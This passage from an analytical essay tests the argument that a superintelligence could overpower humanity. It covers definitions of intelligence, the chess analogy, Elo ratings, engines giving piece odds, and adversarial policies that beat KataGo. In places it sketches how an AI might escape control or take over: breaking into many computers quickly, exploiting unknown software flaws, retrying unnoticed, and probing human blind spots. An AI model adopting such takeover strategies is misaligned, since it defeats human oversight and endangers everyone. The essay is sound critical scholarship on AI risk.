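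He also answers Hanson by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. Intelligence then means efficient optimisation, and people no longer count as highly intelligent just because they are rich. (Legg and Hutter, by contrast, would call a machine intelligent even if it looked up every answer in an enormous table, so long as it performed well.) Once we divide by resources, however, the more intelligent side can lose to the better equipped one. Suppose a burglar achieves 20 bits of optimisation with one unit of resources, and an army achieves 40 bits with forty units. The burglar scores 20 and the army scores 1, but the army would win a fight. The capability premise is therefore no longer true by definition, and it needs evidence again.

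### What an IQ of 200 would leave unchanged

Psychologists often use "intelligence" to mean cognitive abilities themselves. Legg and Hutter quote a statement by 52 experts that calls intelligence "a very general mental capability" involving reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. Legg and Hutter don't dispute the statement, but they use the word to mean the effect of such capacities, whatever the capacities turn out to be.

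Vinding thinks that people who write about AI risk switch between the two meanings without noticing. To show the difference, he asks what would happen if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Our cars would be no faster and our power stations would produce no more energy. We might improve them more quickly, but he argues that there isn't much room for improvement, because most of our machines and energy technology already run at 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows. At 40 per cent, efficiency can double only once. He concludes that a huge rise in cognitive ability would not bring an equal rise in our ability to reach goals, and certainly not overnight.

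The example separates the two meanings, but it is less useful as a guide to conflict. A machine trying to overpower us wouldn't need a more efficient power station than ours if it could take control of the ones we have. Vinding addresses this, saying he finds it extremely difficult to imagine any agent taking over a technological system that depends on so much collaboration. He may be right, but that is an empirical claim, and the distinction between the two meanings doesn't establish it.

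Vinding's main target is an essay by Lukas Gloor called *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*. Gloor uses Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence and adds that the agents most able to achieve goals, "all things considered", are the most likely to shape the future. This is close to a tautology if the definition includes all things, even armies and money. Later Gloor writes that there is no reason to assume humans have reached the maximum level of intelligence, so AI may surpass us soon after it reaches our level. Vinding reads this second claim as mostly about cognitive ability. He compares such reasoning to a motte and bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and, when challenged, retreats to a safer one that sounds the same.

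Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the problem by analysing power instead of intelligence. Patel, for example, argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he heads as legitimate, not because he outsmarted them. On this view, we should ask who would obey a machine, who would give it money or access to equipment, and who could take these away. We could answer these questions about a particular company's AI without deciding how intelligent it is.

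Patel's readers pointed out that this doesn't make intelligence irrelevant. One asked whether Trump would be more effective with ten more IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. These questions are reasonable, because a quality can matter a lot even if the people at the top don't have the most of it. Patel thinks intelligence counts for more in groups. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, which helped it build an empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who has found that a nation's average IQ predicts its fortunes much better than a person's IQ predicts their income. The comparison between nations is hard to interpret, because wealth buys schooling and nutrition, which raise test scores.

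If Patel is right about groups, the lone genius is a poor model of a superintelligence. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Patel's essay argued that thousands of copies of an AI could work together, each combining a great physicist's understanding with Trump's social intuition. That would answer the point about isolated physicists, but only if people can build one machine with both sets of skills and the copies would cooperate.

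### The argument, run twice

With the two meanings apart, we can put each of them into the four-line risk argument. On the cognitive meaning it goes:

1. Humans can build a system that far exceeds them in cognitive ability.
2. That system could overpower humanity if it tried.
3. It might try.
4. So there is a real risk that it overpowers humanity.

Here scores on exams and other mental tasks are evidence for the first line. The second line, the capability premise, is a substantive claim that could be false. A machine might outthink every living physicist and still depend on a few buildings whose electricity people can cut off. A defender of the premise has to show how much cognitive ability adds to an agent's power over opponents, and how much power a takeover needs.

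If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, only the first line of the argument changes. It becomes the claim that humans can build a system that is far better than humanity at reaching its goals, even when humanity opposes it. The capability premise then needs almost no support, because the first line nearly contains it. This works only if the system is compared with humanity as a whole. The technologist Ramez Naam, whom Vinding quotes, describes Intel as a self-improving superintelligence because it uses its own chips to design better ones. Intel can do things that no single person can, but it could not overpower everyone else.

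The first line, meanwhile, has become much harder to believe, because it now claims that engineers can build something that would beat eight billion people in a conflict. A high exam score doesn't show that. Supporting the first line now takes the same evidence that a defender of the cognitive version would need for the second, which is evidence about what thinking can do against armies and off switches.

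Equivocation is the fallacy of using one word in two senses. Someone commits it with "superintelligence" if they cite test scores to show that humans can build one, then rely on the definition to show that it could overpower us. Each step looks fine on its own, but a machine that scores well on tests doesn't necessarily meet the definition.

Equivocating between the two meanings of intelligence can multiply the estimated risk by five, as the invented figures that earlier gave a risk of 1 per cent illustrate. On the cognitive meaning, the chance of building the system is 0.5, the chance that it could then overpower us is 0.2, and the chance that it would try is 0.1. On the goal-achieving meaning, if great cognitive ability is the only route to such a system, the chance of building one is 0.5 times 0.2, or 0.1. It is then practically certain that the system could overpower us, and the chance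 that it would try is still 0.1, so the risk is again 1 per cent. Someone who equivocates takes 0.5 for building the system from the first meaning and 1 for its being able to overpower us from the second, and gets 5 per cent.

So people who openly define intelligence as goal achievement and keep to that definition make no logical mistake. An argument can also use both meanings. A defender can start with cognitive ability and add the premise that a system with that much of it would also have more optimisation power than humanity. This premise serves the same purpose as the original capability premise, and critics can then ask for evidence for it.

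Gloor's essay is a borderline case. Gloor cites DeepMind's success at Atari games, at Go and in cutting the cost of cooling data centres, and expects the trend to lead eventually to superhuman performance "across all domains". If "all domains" includes persuasion, war and holding on to power, Gloor uses one meaning of intelligence throughout but extrapolates very far from games. If it means all mental tasks, the meaning has changed by the point in the argument where the most capable agents shape the future.

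### Do the abilities come as a bundle?

One reply is that ordinary words don't need exact definitions. Scott Alexander's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) describes concepts as bundles of useful correlations. When we say that Mike Tyson is stronger than somebody's grandmother, we mean that he could lift heavier weights, win a wrestling match, grip harder and so on. We have one word for these abilities because they usually go together. If they turned out to be unrelated, we could drop the word. Likewise, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler because he was better at arithmetic, riddles, reading and many other things, though there may be no answer to whether he was smarter than Beethoven.

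Alexander supports this with two correlations. Scores on the verbal and maths parts of the SAT, the American college admissions test, have a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The correlation between a person's grip strength in one hand and the other is 0.76. He argues that if we're happy to talk about strength, we should be happy to talk about intelligence. He adds that each GPT model had done better than the last on both parts of the test. This is a good answer to Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because a definition can pick out a real cluster of abilities even if nobody can say exactly which abilities belong to it.

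But the capability premise holds only if power belongs to the cluster, and the SAT figures don't show whether it does. Alexander's list for Einstein consists almost entirely of mental tasks. The exception is learning mechanical principles to build things faster. Nothing on the list involves getting other people to do what one wants, which toddlers are fairly good at. Patel addresses the relevant correlation, though he offers no data. He suspects that extreme power is correlated even more weakly with skill at abstract reasoning than with height.

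Correlations among human abilities may also not carry over to machines. Alexander attributes them partly to causes such as health, schooling and the size and wiring of the brain, which affect many abilities at once. Legg and Hutter warned that IQ tests assume that the person taking them isn't a collection of special-purpose programs for answering IQ questions. That is safe to assume about people, but a computer could be such a collection, and might get a respectable score while being next to useless at anything else. Today's general models are far from such a machine. Alexander describes training in which one big network improves at many tasks as it grows, which gives some reason to expect these models' abilities to rise together but doesn't show which ones will lag.

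*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post on LessWrong, gives a simple model in which social, spatial and scientific intelligence are separate abilities, each scored from 0 to 100. A mind might score 0, 42 and 98 on the three. Each combination would take a certain effort to build and bring a certain amount of power, and the most powerful combinations need not be the easiest to build. The post still treats general intelligence as possible and most worth worrying about, but it questions the assumption that building one ability brings all the others.

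Alexander also defends the idea of an intelligence explosion, comparing it to a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only a strong person can open it. The steroids then make that person even stronger, and nothing about this is mystical. He says this shows only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, not that one will happen. Similarly, the capability premise can be meaningful and still be false.

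### Doing without the word

Another option is to describe the dangerous machine without calling it intelligent. The blog post *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) quotes an exchange from that year in which Pinker and Aaronson, a computer scientist, argued about this. Repeating his complaint about a miraculous elixir, Pinker objected to treating intelligence as "an undefined superpower" and said we should think instead of mechanisms whose makeup determines what they can and can't do. Aaronson replied that he found the idea of superpowers coherent, and that we arguably have some ourselves. The ability to summon any of several billion people onto a handheld screen would look like a superpower to someone from a few centuries ago.

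Aaronson points to a feat, and anyone can check, without a theory of intelligence, whether a person with a phone can do it. But the example is also a problem for the capability premise. Our brains are much like those of people a few centuries ago, and we have video calls because of accumulated knowledge and the factories, satellites and cables that other people maintain. The blog post mentions Mark Twain's novel about an engineer from Connecticut who wakes up at King Arthur's court and passes for a great magician. He knows far more than Merlin, but the plot doesn't require him to be cleverer. Aaronson expected Pinker to say that AI is therefore one more tool that extends our abilities, like the aeroplane, and the example is compatible with that view too.

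Yudkowsky argued similarly in *Optimization* that a discussion of global danger requires only the idea of a "powerful optimization process". If a machine hacks into the internet, builds molecular nanotechnology and wipes out humanity, everyone dies whether or not the machine is "really intelligent". This answers the philosophical objection that machines only follow rules. But he has described the machine by what it does to us, so this is again the goal-achieving version of the argument, and it depends entirely on the claim that people can build such a machine.

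The definition by Genewein and colleagues, which compares the machine with tens of thousands of experts, doesn't make the capability premise true by definition, because it describes performance at intellectual work and leaves open what would happen in a conflict. A defender of the risk claim must therefore still explain how a machine that had won every research contest would take control from people who didn't want to give it up.

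## Can one know who will win without knowing how?

People who ask how a superintelligence would take control often get a chess analogy in reply. An amateur knows that a champion will beat her, even though she can't say how. Yudkowsky developed this argument in 2008 and still uses it.

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks what it means to call Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, a better player than Mr. G, an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to see any difference in their moves, so in any position he would guess that either man would play the best move he himself could find. His predictions for the two differ only in the result. He gives a high probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won, and a draw or a win for Mr. G would count against that prediction. Four years later, in *The Futility of Intelligence*, Kruel complained that "magic"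 would do just as well as "intelligence" in claims about AI, and a reader replied by pointing to Yudkowsky's essay. The reply is a good one in the case of chess players, because belief in Kasparov's skill rules out a vast number of final positions.

In Yudkowsky's other example, which has no opponent, a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. You couldn't predict any of the turns, but you are confident that you will arrive, and you would be just as confident if your friend lived on the other side of town. Most forecasts work forward from the present one step at a time. This one skips the steps, but you have to believe that your friend wants you to catch your flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

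An amateur who could always foresee Kasparov's next move could play as well as he does by making that move herself. So her failure to foresee it is no reason to doubt that he will win. Yudkowsky later applied this argument to AI, comparing a fight against a smarter AI to a chess game against Stockfish, one of the best programs (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*). He said that you would lose the game, though he couldn't predict the moves, and that he couldn't predict the course of the fight either. In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) expect superintelligences to crush us as easily as modern chess programs crush the best human players. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents our loss of control as the "one easy call" about a future that is otherwise hard to imagine.

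The comparison explains why they don't say exactly how the conflict would go. It also puts humanity in the amateur's position, and that needs a separate argument.

### The story Vinge couldn't write

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge met this problem early. He had in mind a more important sequel to his story "Bookworm, Run!", about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried to write a similar story, the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to believe that writers face this obstacle whenever they imagine a mind greater than their own, and that once such minds exist, the world will "pass beyond our understanding".

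*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the reference site Arbital, takes its name from Vinge but rejects half of his conclusion. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do but fairly sure that it will get what it wants. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, in chess we become surer of the final outcome even as we become less sure of the program's next move.

The article on Vingean uncertainty uses an imaginary chess opponent, RandomBlue, to distinguish this uncertainty from plain ignorance. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, and at every turn you assign a probability to each of its legal moves. RandomBlue picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both opponents, but you would expect to do far better against RandomBlue. You would also interpret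 unlikely moves differently. Deep Blue plays the move it estimates is most likely to win, so if it plays one you thought unlikely, that move is probably better than you realized. If RandomBlue plays a move you thought unlikely, it is probably a blunder.

If you don't know which of the two you are facing, a surprising move won't help you tell, because you gave it the same probability in either case. You have to wait for the result. The same problem arises with real systems. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an AI that searches among options people handle badly, and so surprises us even though it is less competent than we are overall. Unforeseen behavior alone is therefore not a sign that an AI would win.

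Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay doubted that such forecasts had much to do with intelligence. One wrote that a pinball bounces unpredictably and still ends up in the hole, and asked whether that made gravity a genius. Someone made the same point with coins in LessWrong's 2012 rereading of the essay, *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*. We can predict that about half of a long series of tosses will land heads without being able to predict each toss.

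The best answer came from a commenter, who observed that the odds of a left or right bounce at each bumper are enough to prove where the pinball will end up. Predicting that Kasparov will win takes more than the odds of each of his moves, since RandomBlue could have the same odds and lose. We also have to know that he is trying to win and is good at it.

Even then, the game must leave room for skill. Arbital points out that a perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a person who knows the game.

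### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the point about moves into a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be just as smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof doesn't cover every way of predicting a move. If you have a copy of Stockfish and know its settings, you can often find out its next move by running it, and this doesn't make you a brilliant player unless the computer counts as part of you. So the proof applies at most to people who predict by thinking. It also rules out only precise and consistent prediction. Yampolskiy accepts that people can still do better than chance, and any decent player can guess that Stockfish will recapture in a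 queen trade.

More importantly, the proof doesn't show who will win. A brilliant prisoner in solitary confinement may make decisions her guards could never foresee and still remain in her cell. Yampolskiy writes that the developers of Deep Blue and similar systems could predict only that their program would try to win, "and win it did". Deep Blue did win in 1997, but its developers had known its goal just as well in February 1996, when it lost to Kasparov 4–2.

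Yampolskiy also collects views on what we could still predict about a superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected one to colonise space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought that if we knew its makers' values, we might work out what it would do with the matter in that sphere. Nielsen thought it "ridiculous" to say that we could make no useful predictions, since the laws of physics would at least rule out some futures.

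Bostrom's forecast, like the one about Kasparov, names an end state and leaves out the steps. But it describes what a superintelligence would do once nobody could stop it, so it can't support the claim that a superintelligence would be unstoppable.

### What a rating predicts

Chess players can put a number on the amateur's confidence. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the rating system that most chess organisations use. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If d is the stronger player's lead in rating points, then:

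stronger player's expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a 400-point lead, the exponent is −1, ten to that power is 0.1, and 1 ÷ 1.1 is about 0.91. With an 800-point lead, the exponent is −2, and 1 ÷ 1.01 is about 0.99.

| Lead in rating points | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's points in 100 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 24 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 9 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 1 |

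The calculation does not refer to moves. It leaves some doubt about the result of any single game. A player with an expected score of 0.91 might win 91 games in a hundred and lose 9, or win 82 and draw 18.

The ratings come from earlier results. After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected scores. If the constant is 10, a favourite with a 400-point lead gains less than one point for a win and loses about nine for a defeat, so an inflated rating tends to fall as the player plays more games.

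We can also use the formula to estimate a rating lead from a score. *Chess and Informatics*, a history of computer chess from the University at Buffalo, gives the score of the 1997 match as 3.5–2.5 to Deep Blue, which corresponds to a lead of about 58 rating points. Six games are too few to estimate the lead precisely, and a lead that small would make the next match hard to predict.

Programs have become much stronger since then. Recent versions of Stockfish are rated above 3,600 on lists for chess programs, while Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player of his generation, peaked at 2882 in 2014. If we apply the formula to the difference between these ratings, it predicts that Carlsen would score between one and two points in a hundred games.

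But the two figures come from separate pools of players, so we can't simply subtract them. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so 3,600 means nothing by itself, and we could add 1,000 points to every program on the list without changing any forecast about games between programs. A commenter on *The unreasonable feasibility of playing chess under the influence*, a LessWrong post that had expressed a fall in rating as a percentage, raised a related problem by asking whether the Elo scale had a meaningful zero. To compare the two lists, we need many games between humans and programs, but top players have hardly met the best programs on even terms since the mid-2000s. A program's rating also depends on its hardware and on how long it gets for each move.

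The chess forecast holds despite all this because the gap is so wide. If Stockfish's true lead over Carlsen were only 500 points, its expected score would still be about 95 out of 100. The same problem is much worse for the capability premise. A machine may outscore people on exams by a measurable margin, but nobody has a rating for either side in a struggle for control of the world, and no past contests show how exam scores relate to success in one.

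### Before there was a record

The history of computer chess shows that much of the confidence about who will win comes from past results. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master (the rank below grandmaster), bet $1,000 that no computer would defeat him by 1978. According to *Chess and Informatics*, he bet against John McCarthy and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research. Levy won the bet by beating the program Chess 4.7 by 4.5–1.5, losing one game. Kasparov recalls playing thirty-two computers at once in Hamburg in 1985 and winning every game.

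A spectator in Hamburg could have correctly said that she didn't know what moves Kasparov would play but knew he would win. Today she could say the same about Stockfish. The argument that one can predict the winner without predicting the moves is equally good in both cases, so nobody could have used it to tell when to stop backing the human.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay saw nothing strange in such forecasts. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on, because it comes on whenever the room gets too cold. Likewise, Kasparov chooses each move to suit the position, and we know from his track record that he chooses well enough to beat ordinary masters. The thermostat forecast fails if the heater is too small for a hard winter, because the room then stays at 12°C even though the thermostat is set to 20°C.

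Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that Yudkowsky and Soares use the chess engine Stockfish as an example of a system that behaves as if it wants something. Chess is an unusually clear setting because the rules define what Stockfish appears to want and stay fixed throughout the game. If we don't know what a system wants, we can't infer what will happen from the prediction that it will get what it wants.

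A track record can mislead too, especially a short one that somebody picked because it was good. The general in the comments on *The Futility of Intelligence* wins four even battles in a row. If he was equally likely beforehand to be a genius who always wins or an average general, the chance that he is a genius is now 1 ÷ (1 + 1/16) = 16/17, or about 94 per cent.

If 1,000 average generals each fight four even battles, about 62 will win all four by luck, and each will have an explanation for his success. None of them is a genius, so the figure of 94 per cent is wrong for all of them. A commenter compared this to investment companies that start many funds, quietly close the bad ones and advertise the survivors. If one general in a hundred were unbeatable, a general would have to win eleven battles in a row before we could be 95 per cent sure he was one of them.

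Leading chess players have played many hundreds of rated games, far more than the number of battles any general has fought, and their moves are recorded. In *Game Intelligence*, Seven (2023) proposes a way to score each player in a game from the moves, the result and the players' strength, using a chess program as the reference. A method like this could help tell a good player from a lucky one. Nobody has a program that can score a general's decisions in the same way.

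A superintelligence has no record at all, so there is no result to change the mind of someone who starts out thinking it would probably lose to humanity, or of someone who starts out thinking it would win. Other evidence could still justify one starting point over the other. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines all the world's grandmasters working together against AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, at one move a day. Nobody has held this match, but the essay's writer would bet their life savings on AlphaZero. That may be rash, since people with a whole day for each move might find many draws. AlphaZero is still the sensible favourite, because the match closely resembles games that people have played and lost.

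The step from exams and research to a conflict with humanity is much longer. The chess reply shows that it is unreasonable to refuse to believe in the danger until one hears the exact moves, since we couldn't supply them if the machine were stronger than us. But we couldn't supply them for RandomBlue either, so our inability to do so doesn't show that the machine is stronger. A critic can still ask why we should think it is stronger at this particular contest. Chess players would answer by looking up the ratings, and a defender of the capability premise has to find some other evidence of relative strength.

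## Does the chess comparison hold outside chess?

Chess favors the better player more than most contests do. The two sides start with equal forces, see the whole board, follow fixed rules and get the same time on the clock. Chance plays no part, and games are short enough that a program can play millions of them for practice. A struggle between a superintelligence and humanity would differ in all six ways, and some of the differences would help the superintelligence.

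### Playing without a rook

The most obvious difference from chess is that the two sides would start with unequal forces. A new AI system would have no army, no factories and no legal right to own anything, so it would resemble a chess champion who starts with pieces missing. Chess players call this handicap "odds", and engines now give odds to some of the world's best players.

Beating grandmasters in matches that the engine starts without a knight is a recent achievement. An earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, won three games, drew eight and lost ten in three such matches, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, lost its first, against David Navara in March 2024. Its developers then trained a neural network for games that start a piece down. In December it beat Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as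 Navara's. The developers credit the new network in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025).

The table gives the main results. A clock of "3 min + 2 s" means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move. Leela plays fast however much time the human has.

| Human side | Date | Leela gives up | Human's clock | Result for the human side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara | March 2024 | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 6 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
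| Awonder Liang | December 2024 | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 1 win, 7 draws, 6 losses |
| Hikaru Nakamura | By July 2025 | Knight | Blitz | Lost 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | By July 2025 | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 2 wins, 5 draws, 7 losses |
| 17 players, average rating 2166 | November 2025 | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 5 wins, 8 draws, 18 losses |
| Jeffery Xiong | March 2026 | Queen, for the human's knight | 3 min + 1 s | Won 20–14 |

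Nakamura is one of the world's best fast-chess players. Kaufman, a grandmaster who tunes the odds versions of Leela, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that he expected the rook to make more of a difference than it did. Nakamura also drew a match of even faster games in which Leela gave up its queen. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes the queen-for-knight contest, for which Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over thirty games. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower speed, and only Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, came out ahead. The next best score was 25–32.

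Joel Benjamin, a former US champion rated 2473, played Leela at several handicaps, always with 10 minutes plus 3 seconds a move. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2024) gives his scores. To estimate how much skill a piece is worth, we can use the Elo formula to convert each score into the rating lead that would predict it.

| Leela gives up | Benjamin's score | Equivalent rating lead |
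|---|---|---|
| Knight | 10% | Leela by about 370 |
| Rook | 28% | Leela by about 160 |
| Rook and the first move | 43% | Leela by about 50 |
| Queen | 94% | Benjamin by about 480 |

Starting without a queen instead of a knight shifts the balance by about 850 rating points. The figures are rough, because Leela uses different settings at each handicap, but they do show how much skill it takes to make up for a given loss of resources. Nobody has a similar estimate for a superintelligence. We don't know how large a disadvantage in resources it would start with, or how much of that its intelligence would make up for. Some deficits are also too big for any amount of skill to overcome, as in chess, where a player with only a king left can't checkmate even a beginner.

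Thinking time matters more than whether Leela gives up a knight or a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares the slow rook-odds games in the table with blitz games at the same handicap against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Leela won 39 of the blitz games, lost 9 and drew 11. It played like someone rated 2321 in the slow games and 2909 in the blitz games, a difference of about 600 points, though the opponents were different people. Kaufman estimates that in slow chess Leela would break even against a player rated 2600 if it gave up a knight and 2400 if it gave up a rook, a difference of 200 points. By these figures, a slow clock helps the human about three times as much as being ahead by a rook instead of a knight.

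A real conflict has no clock, so the outcome depends a lot on who sets the pace. People have time to think, as in slow chess, if they can switch off a suspicious system and spend a month studying it. But if the system breaks into thousands of computers within minutes, the conflict moves much faster than blitz, which favours the machine.

Kaufman (2025) says in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that Leela does worse at odds if it looks ahead beyond a certain point. A deep search finds the opponent's best replies, so every move looks hopeless and Leela picks the one that would hold out longest against another engine. A shallower search lets it choose moves that a perfect opponent would punish but a person might not. In Jerusalem, no player with an accuracy score below 97 per cent, as measured by Stockfish, beat Leela. Leela therefore relies on human mistakes to make up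 for its missing rook, and a machine that started far behind humanity would likewise depend on our mistakes.

### When the weaker side can't lose

In noughts and crosses, a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a bright child. Players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, and many of these are mirror images or end early, so a person can learn a safe reply to every move and never lose, however intelligent the opponent is.

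Chess is also finite, so perfect play must lead to a fixed result. But the game is too large for anyone to have worked out that result, and engines beat us because we make mistakes. To judge the capability premise, it would therefore help to know which parts of a conflict are simple enough for people to get exactly right. Keeping a computer in a locked room with no network connection is fairly close to noughts and crosses, but stopping every company in the world from connecting one is much more complicated.

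The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman suggest in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that people with AI tools could vastly expand the use of formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it does what its specification requires. That would make some contests in computer security impossible for the defender to lose. The proof wouldn't help against attacks the specification doesn't cover, such as bribing the person who has the password.

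### Luck, secrets and broken rules

Chance usually helps the weaker side. Suppose a coin toss decided half of all chess games. A player with an 800-point lead would then score about 75 per cent instead of 99. In ordinary chess, the Elo formula predicts a score of 75 per cent for a lead of fewer than 200 points. Power cuts and suspicious guards would similarly reduce the chance of success for a takeover that needed many things to go right. But luck helps a machine that can fail without anybody noticing and try again. If each attempt independently had a 10 per cent chance of success, at least one of twenty would succeed about 88 per cent of the time.

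Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, calls games "a very, very unusual thing" in an article that Mind Matters (2021) quotes. Chess and Go are unusual in that both players can see all the pieces. Machines can also beat people when some information is hidden, as the program Libratus did against top professionals at poker. Hidden information helps whichever side knows more about the other. At first that could well be us, because a system's developers decide what it sees and can test it in invented situations without telling it. Our advantage shrinks if the system gets access to the internet, where people have written a great deal about themselves and their defences, while its reasoning remains hard for us to interpret.

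Stockfish's advantage depends on the rules of chess. An amateur who is losing to it can close the laptop, and Stockfish can't stop them. Outside the rules, people have so far had the advantage because they own the hardware. But a superintelligence could also act outside any rules we had in mind, for example by using a software flaw that nobody else had found. The absence of fixed rules therefore helps people as long as they control the machine's surroundings, and after that it helps whoever is better at finding new strategies.

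### A blind spot in a superhuman player

Game programs are so strong in large part because they can practice without consequences. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put its early queen-odds version at about 1800 on the site's rapid rating scale. By December 2025 the odds versions had played over a million games, and an opponent needed to be close to International Master strength to break even in blitz against Leela playing without its queen. Leela can lose a game and start the next from the same position with no harm done, but no machine could practice a struggle for control of the world that way.

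But people can copy a machine and practise against the copy. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for Go, a game in which players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, so that only the adversary learned. The adversary could query KataGo's network while planning a move to predict KataGo's likely replies. It started against early, weak versions and moved up to a stronger one whenever it won often enough.

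The first adversary got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. This adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, but lost all 1,000 games once the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early. So they trained another, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often changed its estimate only one move before the capture.

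The second adversary won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play far better than any human. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72 per cent of the time. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo. Yet the adversary played Go badly enough that amateurs beat it.

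Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied its games, learned the trick and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones, a head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several other leading programs.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions with such rings. The old adversary stopped winning, but after more training it won 47 per cent of games against the improved KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

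- **More training on the dangerous positions.** A new adversary, which got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, won 91 per cent of games against a version from December 2023. Another beat a version from May 2024 in 56 per cent of games, using rings again, even when KataGo searched very deeply.
- **An arms race.** The researchers let an adversary and KataGo take turns to improve for nine rounds. A fresh adversary then won 81 per cent of games with less than 5 per cent of the computing that had gone into the defended program. Its score fell to 4 per cent when KataGo searched more, but the last adversary from the race won 42 per cent even against a very deep search.
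- **A different kind of neural network.** The researchers built a strong Go program on a vision transformer, in case the fault lay in the design of KataGo's network. An adversary beat it in 78 per cent of games.

Defending against any one attack took little computing, but the defence didn't carry over to the next attack, even when a person would hardly have noticed the difference. Tseng and colleagues thought that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, but in their arms race, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. Newer work has tried to reduce the computing this search needs. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), which cites the KataGo result, describes a method called MADRID that looks for situations in which a program plays badly, without training an opponent to find them.

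These studies are a problem for anyone who argues from Stockfish, because they show that a system can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that people can exploit. In early 2022, someone who reasoned that KataGo would win, even though nobody could say how, would have bet on it against any amateur trick and lost. Elo ratings put all players on one scale, but no single scale fits these results, because the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

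Still, finding the weakness took a huge number of games against a version of KataGo that couldn't learn from them. Humanity could search for weaknesses this way in a superintelligence it safely controlled, but probably not in one that had escaped and could change its methods after a defeat. People have blind spots too, and fixing ours takes longer than retraining a network. An AI that talks to millions of people every day has plenty of chances to find those blind spots.

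### Planning for years

Barak and Edelman accept that future AI will be far better than people at programming, hacking and much of science. They doubt that this would let it take over, because a takeover requires years of strategy, and they think extra intelligence helps less with that than with chess.

Barak and Edelman argue that a superintelligence with plans of its own would face people with AI tools, rather than unaided people. Those tools would handle short-term tasks, such as writing a program or designing a bridge, where others can judge the result on its merits. The superintelligence would therefore need to be better than people with such tools at long-term strategy. But the further ahead anyone looks, the less they can predict. Powerful computer models beat simple rules at predicting the weather a few days ahead, though the advantage fades over longer periods. Barak and Edelman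 expect the same of companies and countries, where many unpredictable people interact. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have much of an edge over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

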